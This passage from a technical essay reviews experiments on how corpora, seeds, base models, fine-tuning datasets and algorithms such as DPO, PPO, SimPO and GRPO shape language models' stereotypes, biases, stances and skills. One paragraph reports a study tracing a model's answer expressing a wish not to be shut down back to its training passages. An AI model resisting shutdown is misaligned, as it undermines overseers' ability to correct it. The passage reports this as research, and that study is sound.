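
A new seed changes only the starting weights and the order of the text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights. Average scores were mostly very similar, but on two sets of science questions, the agreement between individual answers from models that differed only in seed was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is compatible with the high correlations that Michaelov and colleagues found, since a small shift in probability can change which of two nearly equally likely answers ranks first.

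In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss jumped during training, and both models ended up less accurate than the other eight. A researcher who had trained only one of those two could have wrongly attributed its lower accuracy to the corpus or the architecture.

### Social stereotypes

The fullest evidence on stereotypes comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 780 checkpoints on two collections of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. One pair is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

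The preference develops early in pretraining. In the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the CrowS-Pairs score was 46.1% before training, 54.9% after 10,000 steps and 58.1% after 130,000 steps, about 6.8% of the way through pretraining. It rose only to 59.7% over the rest of pretraining.

Yahia and colleagues think that models learn stereotypes as they learn other regularities of language, from words that often occur near each other. They measured this in samples of the corpora with pointwise mutual information:

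$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here $u$ is a word for a group and $v$ a word that describes it. The PMI is high when the two words appear within 40 words of each other more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped word from that of the stereotyped one. The larger the difference, the stronger the model's preference for the stereotype tended to be, even after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent in untrained models but consistently present from step 2,000 onwards.

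The researchers also compared final bias scores across ten seeds of Pythia and across the 25 corpora of DataDecide:

| | Ten seeds (Pythia, 410 million weights) | 25 corpora (DataDecide, a billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, standard deviation | 1.21 points | 1.77 points |
| CrowS-Pairs, lowest to highest | 3.9 points | 7.8 points |
| StereoSet, standard deviation | 0.84 points | 1.14 points |
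| StereoSet, lowest to highest | 2.9 points | 4.3 points |

Scores vary somewhat more across corpora than across seeds. The variance across seeds is 47% of the variance across corpora on CrowS-Pairs and 54% on StereoSet. The comparison across corpora used only one seed per corpus, so if seeds matter as much there as in Pythia, about half of the apparent effect of the corpus could be chance.

That is a large assumption. The Pythia models are smaller and were trained on a different corpus, and the ten include the two runs that went wrong, which have the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores. Without those two, the standard deviation across seeds falls from 1.21 to 0.73 points, and the variance across seeds is only about 17% of the variance across corpora.

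The comparison also varies by type of stereotype. CrowS-Pairs scores for physical appearance varied by 19 points across seeds and 15 across corpora, but only 72 pairs deal with appearance, so each pair is worth 1.4 points. Scores for gender, which has 320 pairs, varied by 4.4 points across seeds and 11.6 across corpora. Van der Wal and colleagues had already suspected that much of the variation in their own gender-bias scores came from unreliable tests.

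The make-up of a corpus does not predict its bias score in any simple way. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by about 1.9 for another. Removing Reddit from the Dolma corpus brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. A blend of 75% DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, and 25% Dolma had a higher StereoSet score than either corpus alone.

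Some of this is probably noise, because each CrowS-Pairs score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, although comparisons between models on the same sentences are usually somewhat more precise. The corpora were also built to improve skills, not to change stereotypes. A quality filter's effect on stereotypes depends on which documents remain for it to remove, and leaving out Reddit raises the share of every other source.

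The largest change does fit a pattern in which stricter selection of educational documents generally lowers the CrowS-Pairs score further. DCLM-Baseline had a score of 59.2%, and keeping only the 3% of its documents that another classifier rated most educational lowered it to 52.0%. Two less strict selections with the same classifier gave 54.9% and 55.4%, and the loosest gave 58.6%. The three stricter selections lowered the StereoSet score by only about two points.

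### Testing single documents

Two corpora differ in countless ways at once. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, narrow the question to a single passage: if the training data contained one more copy of it, how would the model's answer change? Retraining the model for every passage would cost far too much, so researchers use an approximation:

$$\text{influence}(z) \approx -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

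Here $z$ is the passage, $L(z,\theta)$ is the model's loss on it, and $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The last factor gives the direction in which the passage moves the weights. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the whole training loss and represents how strongly the other data counteract that movement. The first factor measures how much $f$ changes when the weights change.

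Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) extends the method from models with at most hundreds of millions of weights to one with 52 billion. One of the answers it examines expressed a wish not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the passages that most influenced this answer merely shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing". In the largest model, the most influential passages dealt with related themes, such as the survival instinct. How a passage affects a model thus seems to depend on the model's size, which is an interaction between data and architecture. A small fraction of the passages had most of the influence, but even the strongest each contributed little.

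In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained models to measure effects that influence scores only estimate. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion weights, changed some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training with everything else the same. Results varied slightly even when they repeated a run from the same weights with the same documents in the same order, which they attribute to dividing the work among many chips. They therefore ran each condition three or five times.

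In one experiment, researchers chose facts that the model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and replaced the documents that mentioned both names. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

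Exam-style questions often have no pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used two standard methods, keyword search and search by similarity of meaning, and replaced the thousand best matches for each question. On one set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48% with keyword search and to 59% with similarity search, compared with 25% for guessing. Both methods therefore found documents that mattered, but the model must have learned much of the material from documents that the searches missed or from text it had trained on earlier.

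The same procedure works for stereotypes. A model may identify whom "she" refers to more accurately when the person is a nurse than when the person is a developer. The researchers found professions for which OLMo 2 had such a bias and swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. The accuracy gap shrank in both model sizes, for both mostly male and mostly female professions.

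This edit changed the association between profession and gender directly, whereas the corpora that Yahia and colleagues compared changed such associations only as a side effect of other decisions. That is probably why the edit's effect was easier to predict. But the experiment covers only a short part of early pretraining, and the model might relearn the stereotype from later text.

### From base model to assistant

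Yahia and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through post-training as well. In the one-billion-weight version, the CrowS-Pairs score was 59.7% at the end of pretraining, 59.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after DPO and 59.7% in the finished assistant. Scores for individual categories changed somewhat more, with race falling from 59.5% to 56.3% and nationality rising from 53.2% to 57.9%.

They also looked for the source of the preference inside small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They added noise to the model's internal representation of the word for a group, such as "Italy", then restored the original values in one place at a time to see where the preference came back. These places were almost the same before and after post-training. Values copied from the base model into the assistant restored the preference about as well as the assistant's own values did. Post-training changed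 the strength of the preference only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

From this, Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining to reduce bias effectively. The evidence does not quite support that, because their scores compare the probabilities of two sentences that a person wrote in advance, while a chatbot's user sees only what the model writes. An assistant could give the stereotyped sentence a higher probability and still object when a user asks it to agree. The researchers also tried BBQ, a test in which the model answers questions, but the two smaller versions of OLMo 2 tended to choose particular answer letters whatever the question, even after post-training. A low bias score on that test may therefore mean very little.

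Skills and stereotypes can be measured in base models because both show up in the probabilities the models assign to text. In these small models the corpus affected skills more than the model recipe did, and the pronoun experiment shows that changing word associations in the text can change a stereotype. An assistant's manner is harder to study this way because a base model has no settled way of greeting, hedging or refusing, and none of these tests measures warmth, length or formatting. To find out whether a corpus affects an assistant's manner, an experimenter would have to put base models trained on different corpora through the same post-training and compare the resulting assistants.

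## Fine-tuning experiments that cross base model, dataset and method

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a new model for every comparison, so those who study assistants usually start from base models that others have published. They fine-tune each one on several datasets, or with several methods, and see which choice makes the most difference. They treat the base model as one factor, although it combines all the choices its makers made in building it.

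### Swapping instruction data between two models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated where language models' cognitive biases come from. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They tested 32 biases by asking each question in a neutral form and in a form that would bias a person. For anchoring, the biasing form first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% to some purpose, and then how much it will allocate. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two forms, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the answers lean the way people's do, and a negative score means the opposite.

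The researchers chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because ordinary fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, fine-tuning had moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. T5 had been fine-tuned on Flan, a collection of single questions and answers from more than a thousand language tasks, and OLMo on Tülu 2, which is weighted towards conversations between users and assistants. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on each dataset, which they call cross-tuning, with three random seeds per combination.

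T5 mostly did not come to resemble OLMo after training on Tülu 2, which it should have done if the instruction data had caused the biases. On the two biases that had gone in opposite directions, most T5 models stayed positive and most OLMo models stayed negative, whichever dataset they were trained on. The researchers also treated the scores of each of the 32 models as a point in space. Models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart and models with different bases 1.33. Models with the same instruction data were on average 1.24 apart and those with different data 1.28.

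The base model mattered more than the instruction dataset, but neither explains much of the variance in the bias scores. Itzhak and colleagues also report the Calinski–Harabasz index, from which shares of variance can be estimated. The base model accounts for roughly 20% and the dataset for roughly 13%, compared with about 9% for an arbitrary split of the models into two groups. Most of the variance comes from the random seeds and from the interaction between base model and dataset. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another, and the choice of dataset made more difference to the OLMo models than to the T5 models.

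The phrase "planted in pretraining" also needs some care, because the reported scores for the two base models before fine-tuning all lie between −0.03 and 0.09. The large biases appeared only after fine-tuning, and their direction depended on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues infer from the pattern of results that pretraining creates a latent bias and fine-tuning brings it out. They do not measure the latent bias directly.

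The experiment also doesn't show what in pretraining was responsible. OLMo and T5 were trained on different corpora, but T5 also has more weights, processes the prompt with a separate part of its network, and was trained to fill gaps in text instead of predicting the next token. "Pretraining" here therefore includes architecture and loss as well as data. The researchers repeated the analysis with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on Tülu 2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. These models also grouped by base model. Architecture is a less likely cause there, since Llama 2 and Mistral are the same size and have similar architectures, but their pretraining corpora and training settings still differed.

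Some choices in the main experiment may have exaggerated the base model's influence. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting bias scores, averaged over seeds, correlated only moderately with those of the published fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The developers of the Llama 2 and Mistral versions had fine-tuned all the weights, so LoRA cannot explain the result for those models. But Tülu 2 contains examples from both Flan and ShareGPT, so each swap replaced less of the data than it seems to.

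### Weighing honesty against kindness

Tact is something users notice more readily than anchoring. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured it with a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical test, someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately gives one star out of five. The baker asks how it tasted, and the speaker picks one of eight phrases, which are four descriptions and their negations. The higher the utility of a phrase $u$, the more likely the speaker is to choose it:

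$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log P(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s) \mid u\right] + \omega_{\text{pre}} \log P(\phi \mid u)$$

Here $s$ is the speaker's true rating, and the probabilities describe what a listener would infer from the phrase. The first term, for informing, is high when the listener can work out the rating, so "terrible" does well for a one-star cake. The second term is for pleasing the listener, and $V(s)$ is the number of stars, so "amazing" does well. The third term, for appearing well, is high when the listener infers the balance of motives the speaker wants to convey. This balance, $\phi$, runs from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). "Not amazing" can score well here because the listener hears both the bad news and the attempt to soften it.

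The three weights $\omega$ express how much each consideration counts. Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same multiple-choice questions and estimated $\omega$ and $\phi$ from the models' answers. For comparison, $\phi$ was 0.49 for people told to be informative and 0.37 for people told to be kind.

The crossed experiment trained two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on two feedback datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) with two methods (DPO and PPO), giving eight combinations. UltraFeedback contains machine-written answers rated for qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. HH-RLHF records which answers people chose as more helpful or more harmless. Before DPO or PPO, every model went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

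Qwen put more weight on informing and less on looking good than Llama did, with either dataset and either method. As one would expect from the datasets' purposes, UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing and HH-RLHF to more on pleasing, but neither made the two models alike. The methods mostly gave similar results, except on $\phi$, where the difference between the starting models largely disappeared under PPO but persisted under DPO. Under PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7, while under DPO, Qwen rose almost to 1 and Llama kept a more even balance.

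Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining data "may have an outsized impact". But no run varied the pretraining data alone, and the starting models were "Instruct" versions rather than base models in the usual sense. Alibaba and Meta had already trained them into assistants, each using its own example answers, ratings and algorithms. Llama's greater emphasis on appearances could equally come from Meta's web corpus or from its raters' taste. The shared round of supervised fine-tuning may also have made the models more alike.

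The design also limits how much the other two factors could matter. In all the PPO runs, the same published reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers in place of the datasets' own ratings, so the datasets could affect those runs only through their prompts and the earlier fine-tuning. Murthy and colleagues give two reasons why PPO and DPO gave such similar results: ArmoRM's own training data included the same two datasets, and they trained for only one pass through the data.

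### How fine-tuning data and algorithms change stances

Bhatia and colleagues give fine-tuning data a much larger role. They measured models' values on 11 topics, using questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts from people in 75 countries. For each topic, GPT-4o classified the stance of a model's answers to 50 questions as support, neutral or oppose. The model's value on that topic is the average probability of each stance across those answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also classified 25,000 of the answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time.

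They then describe each change with two numbers. If $v_s(t)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at step $t$, the drift magnitude between two steps is

$$M_s(t,t') = v_s(t') - v_s(t)$$

and the drift time is the share of the training steps that pass before $v_s$ comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat made every model more neutral on all 11 topics. On abortion, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.73 in the small Llama 3 model, by 0.58 in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and by 0.40 in one with 8 billion. The drift time was usually 0.09, when the researchers first saved the weights, so the change may have been even faster. Murthy and colleagues likewise found that most of the change in their models came in the first quarter of preference training. Models change early partly because many training recipes start with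 large steps and then shrink them. In Bhatia and colleagues' schedule, nearly half of the total step size falls in the first quarter of training.

This experiment and cross-tuning measured different things, so their results need not contradict each other. Drift magnitude leaves out the starting point. A model that goes from 10% to 20% supportive answers has the same drift as one that goes from 60% to 70%, although the second ends up far more supportive. Drift therefore omits whatever the base model contributed to the final stance, whereas the bias scores in cross-tuning include it. The two experiments also tested different behaviours. WildChat's cautious answers give a model examples of neutrality to learn from, but neither Flan nor Tülu 2 was designed to train anchoring, and a dataset with few relevant examples changes the base model's tendencies less.

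Preference optimization came next, with PPO, DPO and a third method, SimPO, which has no reference model:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\log \pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\log \pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$, gives the average log-probability per token, so long answers don't score lower merely because they are long. The margin $\gamma$ sets how much higher the better answer should score than the worse one.

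Training on UltraFeedback with PPO, DPO or SimPO changed stances little in most cases. In the small Llama model already trained on WildChat, support for immigration rose by 0.11 under PPO, 0.02 under DPO and 0.18 under SimPO. The researchers call such drift minimal, which slightly understates it, since SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. Still, little drift would be expected from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, because their preference pairs differ mainly in style, not stance.

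To see what the algorithms would do with a clearer signal, the researchers made their own preference data. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answered each of 9,453 prompts twice, once in favour of a position and once against. One version of the dataset marked the supportive answer as better, and the other reversed the labels. The texts were identical in both. The table gives the change in net support for abortion, meaning the probability of a supportive answer minus that of an opposed one, for models that had started from WildChat:

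| | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion weights, supportive answers preferred | −0.01 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion weights, opposed answers preferred | −0.02 | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, supportive answers preferred | −0.01 | +0.82 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, opposed answers preferred | −0.01 | −0.66 | −0.02 |

Reversing the labels had a very large effect under DPO and almost none under PPO. The labels account for about 49% of the variance among the six Llama results, the algorithm for 5%, and the interaction between the two, along with any chance differences, for the other 46%. No algorithm strongly favoured one side of the abortion question, but the algorithms differed in how strongly they responded to the labels. Looking only at average effects would therefore make the choice of algorithm seem almost irrelevant.

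#### Why the three methods differ

PPO did move models that had started from Alpaca, so the KL penalty, to which Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability, is only part of the explanation. When opposed answers were preferred, PPO raised the probability of opposing immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. The appendix gives the same figures for a Llama and a Qwen model, so one set is almost certainly a copying error, but whichever model they belong to changed a lot. The starting dataset probably matters because PPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Models trained on WildChat hedge nearly all the time, while those trained on Alpaca take sides more often and so produce some opposed answers for PPO to reinforce.

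DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it can push a model towards a stance it would hardly ever express unprompted. According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO amplifies stances that are already common and shifts a model only partway towards rare ones. Their example is immigration in the small Llama model. Support rose by 0.53 when supportive answers were preferred, and the main text also reports a 0.46 shift in support when opposing answers were preferred. The appendix shows that the 0.46 is the rise in opposition, while support fell by 0.06. The rises in support and opposition are therefore nearly the same size.

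On abortion, the same model moved slightly further towards opposition (0.90) than towards support (0.84). The pattern does appear in Qwen3, where support for immigration rose by 0.56 in one condition and opposition by only 0.16 in the other. How far DPO can move a model against its starting stance therefore seems to depend on the model and the topic. The DPO loss gives no extra weight to stances that are already common. It uses the ratio of each answer's current probability to its starting probability, and at the first step every ratio is 1.

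Their account of DPO's $\beta$ is also doubtful. They write that a smaller $\beta$ made models drift less by keeping them closer to the reference model. But $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO derives, so a smaller value should let the model move further. The DPO loss implies the same, because it depends on $\beta$ multiplied by the gap between the two log-ratios. For that product to reach 2, the gap must be 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. The researchers describe the effect of $\beta$ under PPO in the usual way, so the sentence about DPO is probably a slip.

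SimPO has no reference model to limit drift, yet it moved stances less than DPO. The researchers suspected that the margin $\gamma$ was the reason, but when they varied it, the drift stayed much the same. A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate. They followed published recommendations for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as the one for PPO and SimPO. Some of DPO's greater effect may therefore come from larger steps rather than its loss. The experiment compares the three methods as practitioners would use them, but it does not isolate the effects of their loss functions.

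### Skills instead of opinions

An older experiment asked which choices in preference training improve a model's abilities. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from a single model, the 13-billion-weight version of Tülu 2, and scored it on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They first ran DPO on 14 preference datasets. The average score, 56.8 before preference training, ended anywhere between 51.5 and 61.0. Then they ran both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, with the same labelled pairs for each method:

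| Preference dataset | All tests, DPO | All tests, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

The dataset accounts for about 96% of the variance in the overall average, and the algorithm for less than 3%. On coding, however, the dataset's share falls to about 43% and the algorithm's rises to 37%, mainly because DPO did badly with StackExchange and Nectar. PPO did better on coding and worse on truthfulness, and these differences partly cancel out in the average. Lambert, whose textbook also gives priority to data, was one of the experimenters.

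Ivison and colleagues report gains of up to 8% from better preference data and up to 2.5% in mathematics from using PPO instead of DPO. The two figures have different baselines. The first compares a model trained on good preference data with one that had no preference training, so it includes whatever DPO contributed. The second compares two methods that both used the data. Averages from the table make a fairer comparison. Changing the dataset moved the average by up to 6.3 points, while changing the algorithm moved it by 0.7 points on average and at most 1.2.

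How the same answers are scored could matter as much as the algorithm. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as honesty. When the researchers chose the better answer by averaging the separate scores, DPO reached 61.0, against 60.3 with the overall score. That difference of 0.7 equals PPO's average advantage.

In the safety tests, the difference between DPO and PPO depended on the dataset. Chatbot Arena collects votes from volunteers who compare chatbots' answers. Training on these votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 under DPO and to 79.4 under PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. With each of the other four datasets, the two algorithms scored less than a point apart on safety, so a developer who tested only those four would have missed the 12-point difference.

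### What a difference between base models can mean

The three experiments that compared PPO with DPO found that, with ordinary preference data, the choice between them usually mattered less than the dataset or the starting model. All four experiments also found that models keep much of what they learned before a stage of training. Ivison and colleagues saw this most clearly in factual knowledge, where scores stayed within about a point of one another across all 14 preference datasets.

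Evidence that the base model matters most does not show that data matters most, because a base model is the product of an architecture, a tokenizer, a loss, an optimizer and a length of training as well as trillions of words. These usually all change together from one model to the next. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their Llama 2 model with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion weights, the average score after DPO on UltraFeedback rose from 61.0 to 64.1. The new model was smaller, so size cannot explain the gain, but Meta had changed both the corpus and the tokenizer, and trained for longer. In the experiment on tact, the difference between Qwen and Llama also includes the two companies' post-training, and therefore their reinforcement learning as well as their pretraining data.

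By contrast, the comparison of WildChat with Alpaca nearly isolates the effect of the data. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models with the same loss, and the main difference was the text, although the larger dataset also meant more training steps. When preference optimization later gives different results for the WildChat and Alpaca models, one can trace the difference to the earlier data, which is not possible for OLMo and T5.

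In pretraining experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, changing the corpus altered the relation between general and test loss far more than changing the architecture did. If the same were true of cognitive biases and tact, most of the base model's effect would come from its training data. But those experiments measured how well models predict correct answers, and none included a model trained to fill gaps in text, as T5 was.

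Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers may reduce biases more effectively during pretraining than afterwards, for example by finding and removing harmful training examples. Their results are a reason to test several base models before choosing one. The results are weaker evidence for filtering the corpus, because the bias might come from the architecture, loss or tokenizer, which filtering doesn't change.

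## Experiments that keep the data and change the post-training algorithm

A researcher can isolate an algorithm's effect by training copies of the same model on the same problems with different methods. The training data still rarely match exactly, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate existing answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) has it learn from answers it writes itself. The results also depend heavily on what the researcher measures, since a change of method may hardly affect skills outside the training task but greatly affect how much the model forgets.

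### Skill at the trained task

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did about 240 training runs with the same software so that the methods would not differ in incidental details of the code. The models were Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 in four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They were trained on 7,473 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, with the same optimizer and learning rate for every method.

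Researchers have published many modified versions of the DPO loss since 2023. Li trained the 1.5-billion-weight model five times with plain DPO and five times with each of 19 modifications. Models trained with plain DPO solved 49.8% of new problems on average. The best modification, ORPO, raised this to 53.9%, and the worst, SimPO, lowered it to 38.2%. With 19 comparisons, some differences can look significant by chance, so Li divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 and accepted only p-values below 0.0026. By this standard, SimPO was significantly worse than plain DPO, but ORPO's lead was not significant, with a p-value of 0.013.

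Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes the score by about one percentage point, but the runs can't establish this. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points failed the significance test, so a true advantage of one point would almost certainly have failed too, although Li writes that the design could detect one. A bug also kept the training examples in the same order for every seed, and 12 of the 20 versions finished with identical losses in all five runs, so the spread between their runs is a poor measure of chance variation. The runs give no good reason to prefer any of the modifications to plain DPO, but they do show that a bad choice can lower the score by 11.5 points.

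The ranking of methods also changed with the size of the model. IPO and KTO in this table are two of the DPO modifications, and the figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | not run |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

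SimPO went from last place to first, and SFT went from the best of the methods that use fixed answers to the worst. Much of this reversal comes from formatting, because the scoring program counts only answers written in a set form. At 7 billion weights, a more lenient program would raise SFT's score by 3.9 points and lower SimPO's by 4.9, leaving them less than a point apart. The test is meant to measure mathematical ability rather than format, though format is also part of how a chatbot behaves.

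The differences almost vanished outside the trained task. Five methods that differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion weights were within 0.54 points of one another on a set of competition problems, and within 0.47 points on the average of three general reasoning tests. None of them moved the general reasoning average by more than 0.3 points from its starting value. Training on a few thousand word problems at a low learning rate gave the models little opportunity to change in other ways, whichever loss function was used.

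Changing the dataset instead produces larger effects. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, kept DPO and its settings fixed and trained the same models on five public preference datasets. Average scores over 14 tests ranged from 50.2 to 54.0 for a Llama model and from 57.0 to 59.6 for a Qwen model. The gaps were larger on individual tests. A dataset of only programming tasks raised the Llama model's score on one coding test from 57.9 to 70.7 and lowered its score on a set of science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. But these datasets cover many more subjects than GSM8K, so the comparison with Li's half-point is uneven.

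Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that improving the preferred answers in preference pairs consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

Li ranks model size as the largest influence on performance, followed by the kind of training, whether the model generates its own answers, and finally the loss function. Li also advises developers to invest in better data before new losses. This may well be good advice, but the ranking does not compare datasets. The effect of the kind of training also partly reflects data, because the SFT runs imitated reference solutions while the preference methods learned from pairs of answers that the model had written itself.

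### What GRPO learns from failed attempts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) makes a stricter comparison by using the same problems and the same answer-checking program for two methods, GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each problem, the model has to filter and transform a range of whole numbers, such as 7 to 32, and report a count, sum or similar result. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the model answer each problem many times, then trains it to imitate the answers that the program marks correct.

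Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, and in the main comparison they used 73 problems that this model could solve some of the time. On 300 new problems, GRPO scored 77.8% and rejection sampling scored 66.9%, no better than the starting model's 67.3%. Chaudhry tuned rejection sampling more carefully, trying 27 combinations of settings and problem sets for it but only a single published recipe for GRPO. GRPO used more answers, 19,200 against 14,016, but with equal numbers it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of problems.

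GRPO uses attempts that rejection sampling throws away. On a set of 100 problems of mixed difficulty, rejection sampling kept 7,961 of its 19,200 answers. These all carry the same weight, and only 595 came from the hard problems, so the model mostly practised what it could already do. Under GRPO, if one answer in a group of eight is right, the advantage formula gives it a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. If seven are right, each gets about 0.4 and the wrong one about −2.6. Rare successes on hard problems and rare mistakes on easy ones therefore have the most influence. The scores fit this account. On the hardest third of the test problems, the untrained model scored 29%, the rejection-sampling models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%.

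Another difference is that GRPO's answers came from the current version of the model at each of 300 steps, whereas all the answers for rejection sampling came from the untrained model. To measure the effect of this, Chaudhry ran rejection sampling in three rounds and drew new answers from the latest model for the second and third. The score rose to 70.1%, which closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The other 7.7 points reflect the combined effects of failed attempts, comparison within groups, more frequent resampling, a higher learning rate and a larger number of answers, which the experiment cannot separate.

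Even the 3.2 is uncertain, because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. It may also underestimate the benefit of fresh answers. Chaudhry cites two groups of researchers who generated new answers at every step and found that training on filtered answers came close to GRPO. All the new evidence comes from one artificial task and one base model, with three runs per method.

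Two further runs kept the GRPO algorithm and the problems but replaced the checker's verdicts. The model scored 63.7% when any answer in the right format was rewarded, and 47.7%, well below its starting score, when rewards were decided by coin toss. The matching run with correct verdicts scored 78.7%. These are single runs, but the differences are larger than any between GRPO and rejection sampling, which suggests that accurate feedback matters more than the choice between those two algorithms.

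After GRPO, the model regularly solved problems it had previously solved only occasionally, as expected from Reflection AI's equation for the growth of a behaviour. GRPO did not enable it to solve new kinds of problem. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO models about 96%.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, measured a behaviour that most of their rewards did not target. They gave models a passage that contradicted a fact the models had learned, and counted how often the answers followed the passage instead of the learned fact. The starting model, with 1.5 billion weights, followed the passage in 56% of the cases where its answer clearly matched one or the other. GRPO with a reward for correct answers to ordinary questions raised that reward from 0.44 to 0.56, but raised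 the rate of following the passage by only 0.6 percentage points on average. SFT on examples of such conflicts raised the rate by 6.3 points, and DPO raised it by 9.2. On questions like those in its training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 59% to 96%.

This apparently large effect of the algorithm could also reflect the data, because DPO's training pairs dealt directly with conflicts between passage and memory, while most of the GRPO runs had no such examples. Gupta and Gupta point out that the data and the objective vary together in their recipes. They also found that the parts of the network most responsible for following the passage were nearly the same before and after training, and they reproduced 35% of DPO's gain by changing the internals of the untrained model. Here too, post-training seems to have strengthened something the model could already do.

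### Forgetting

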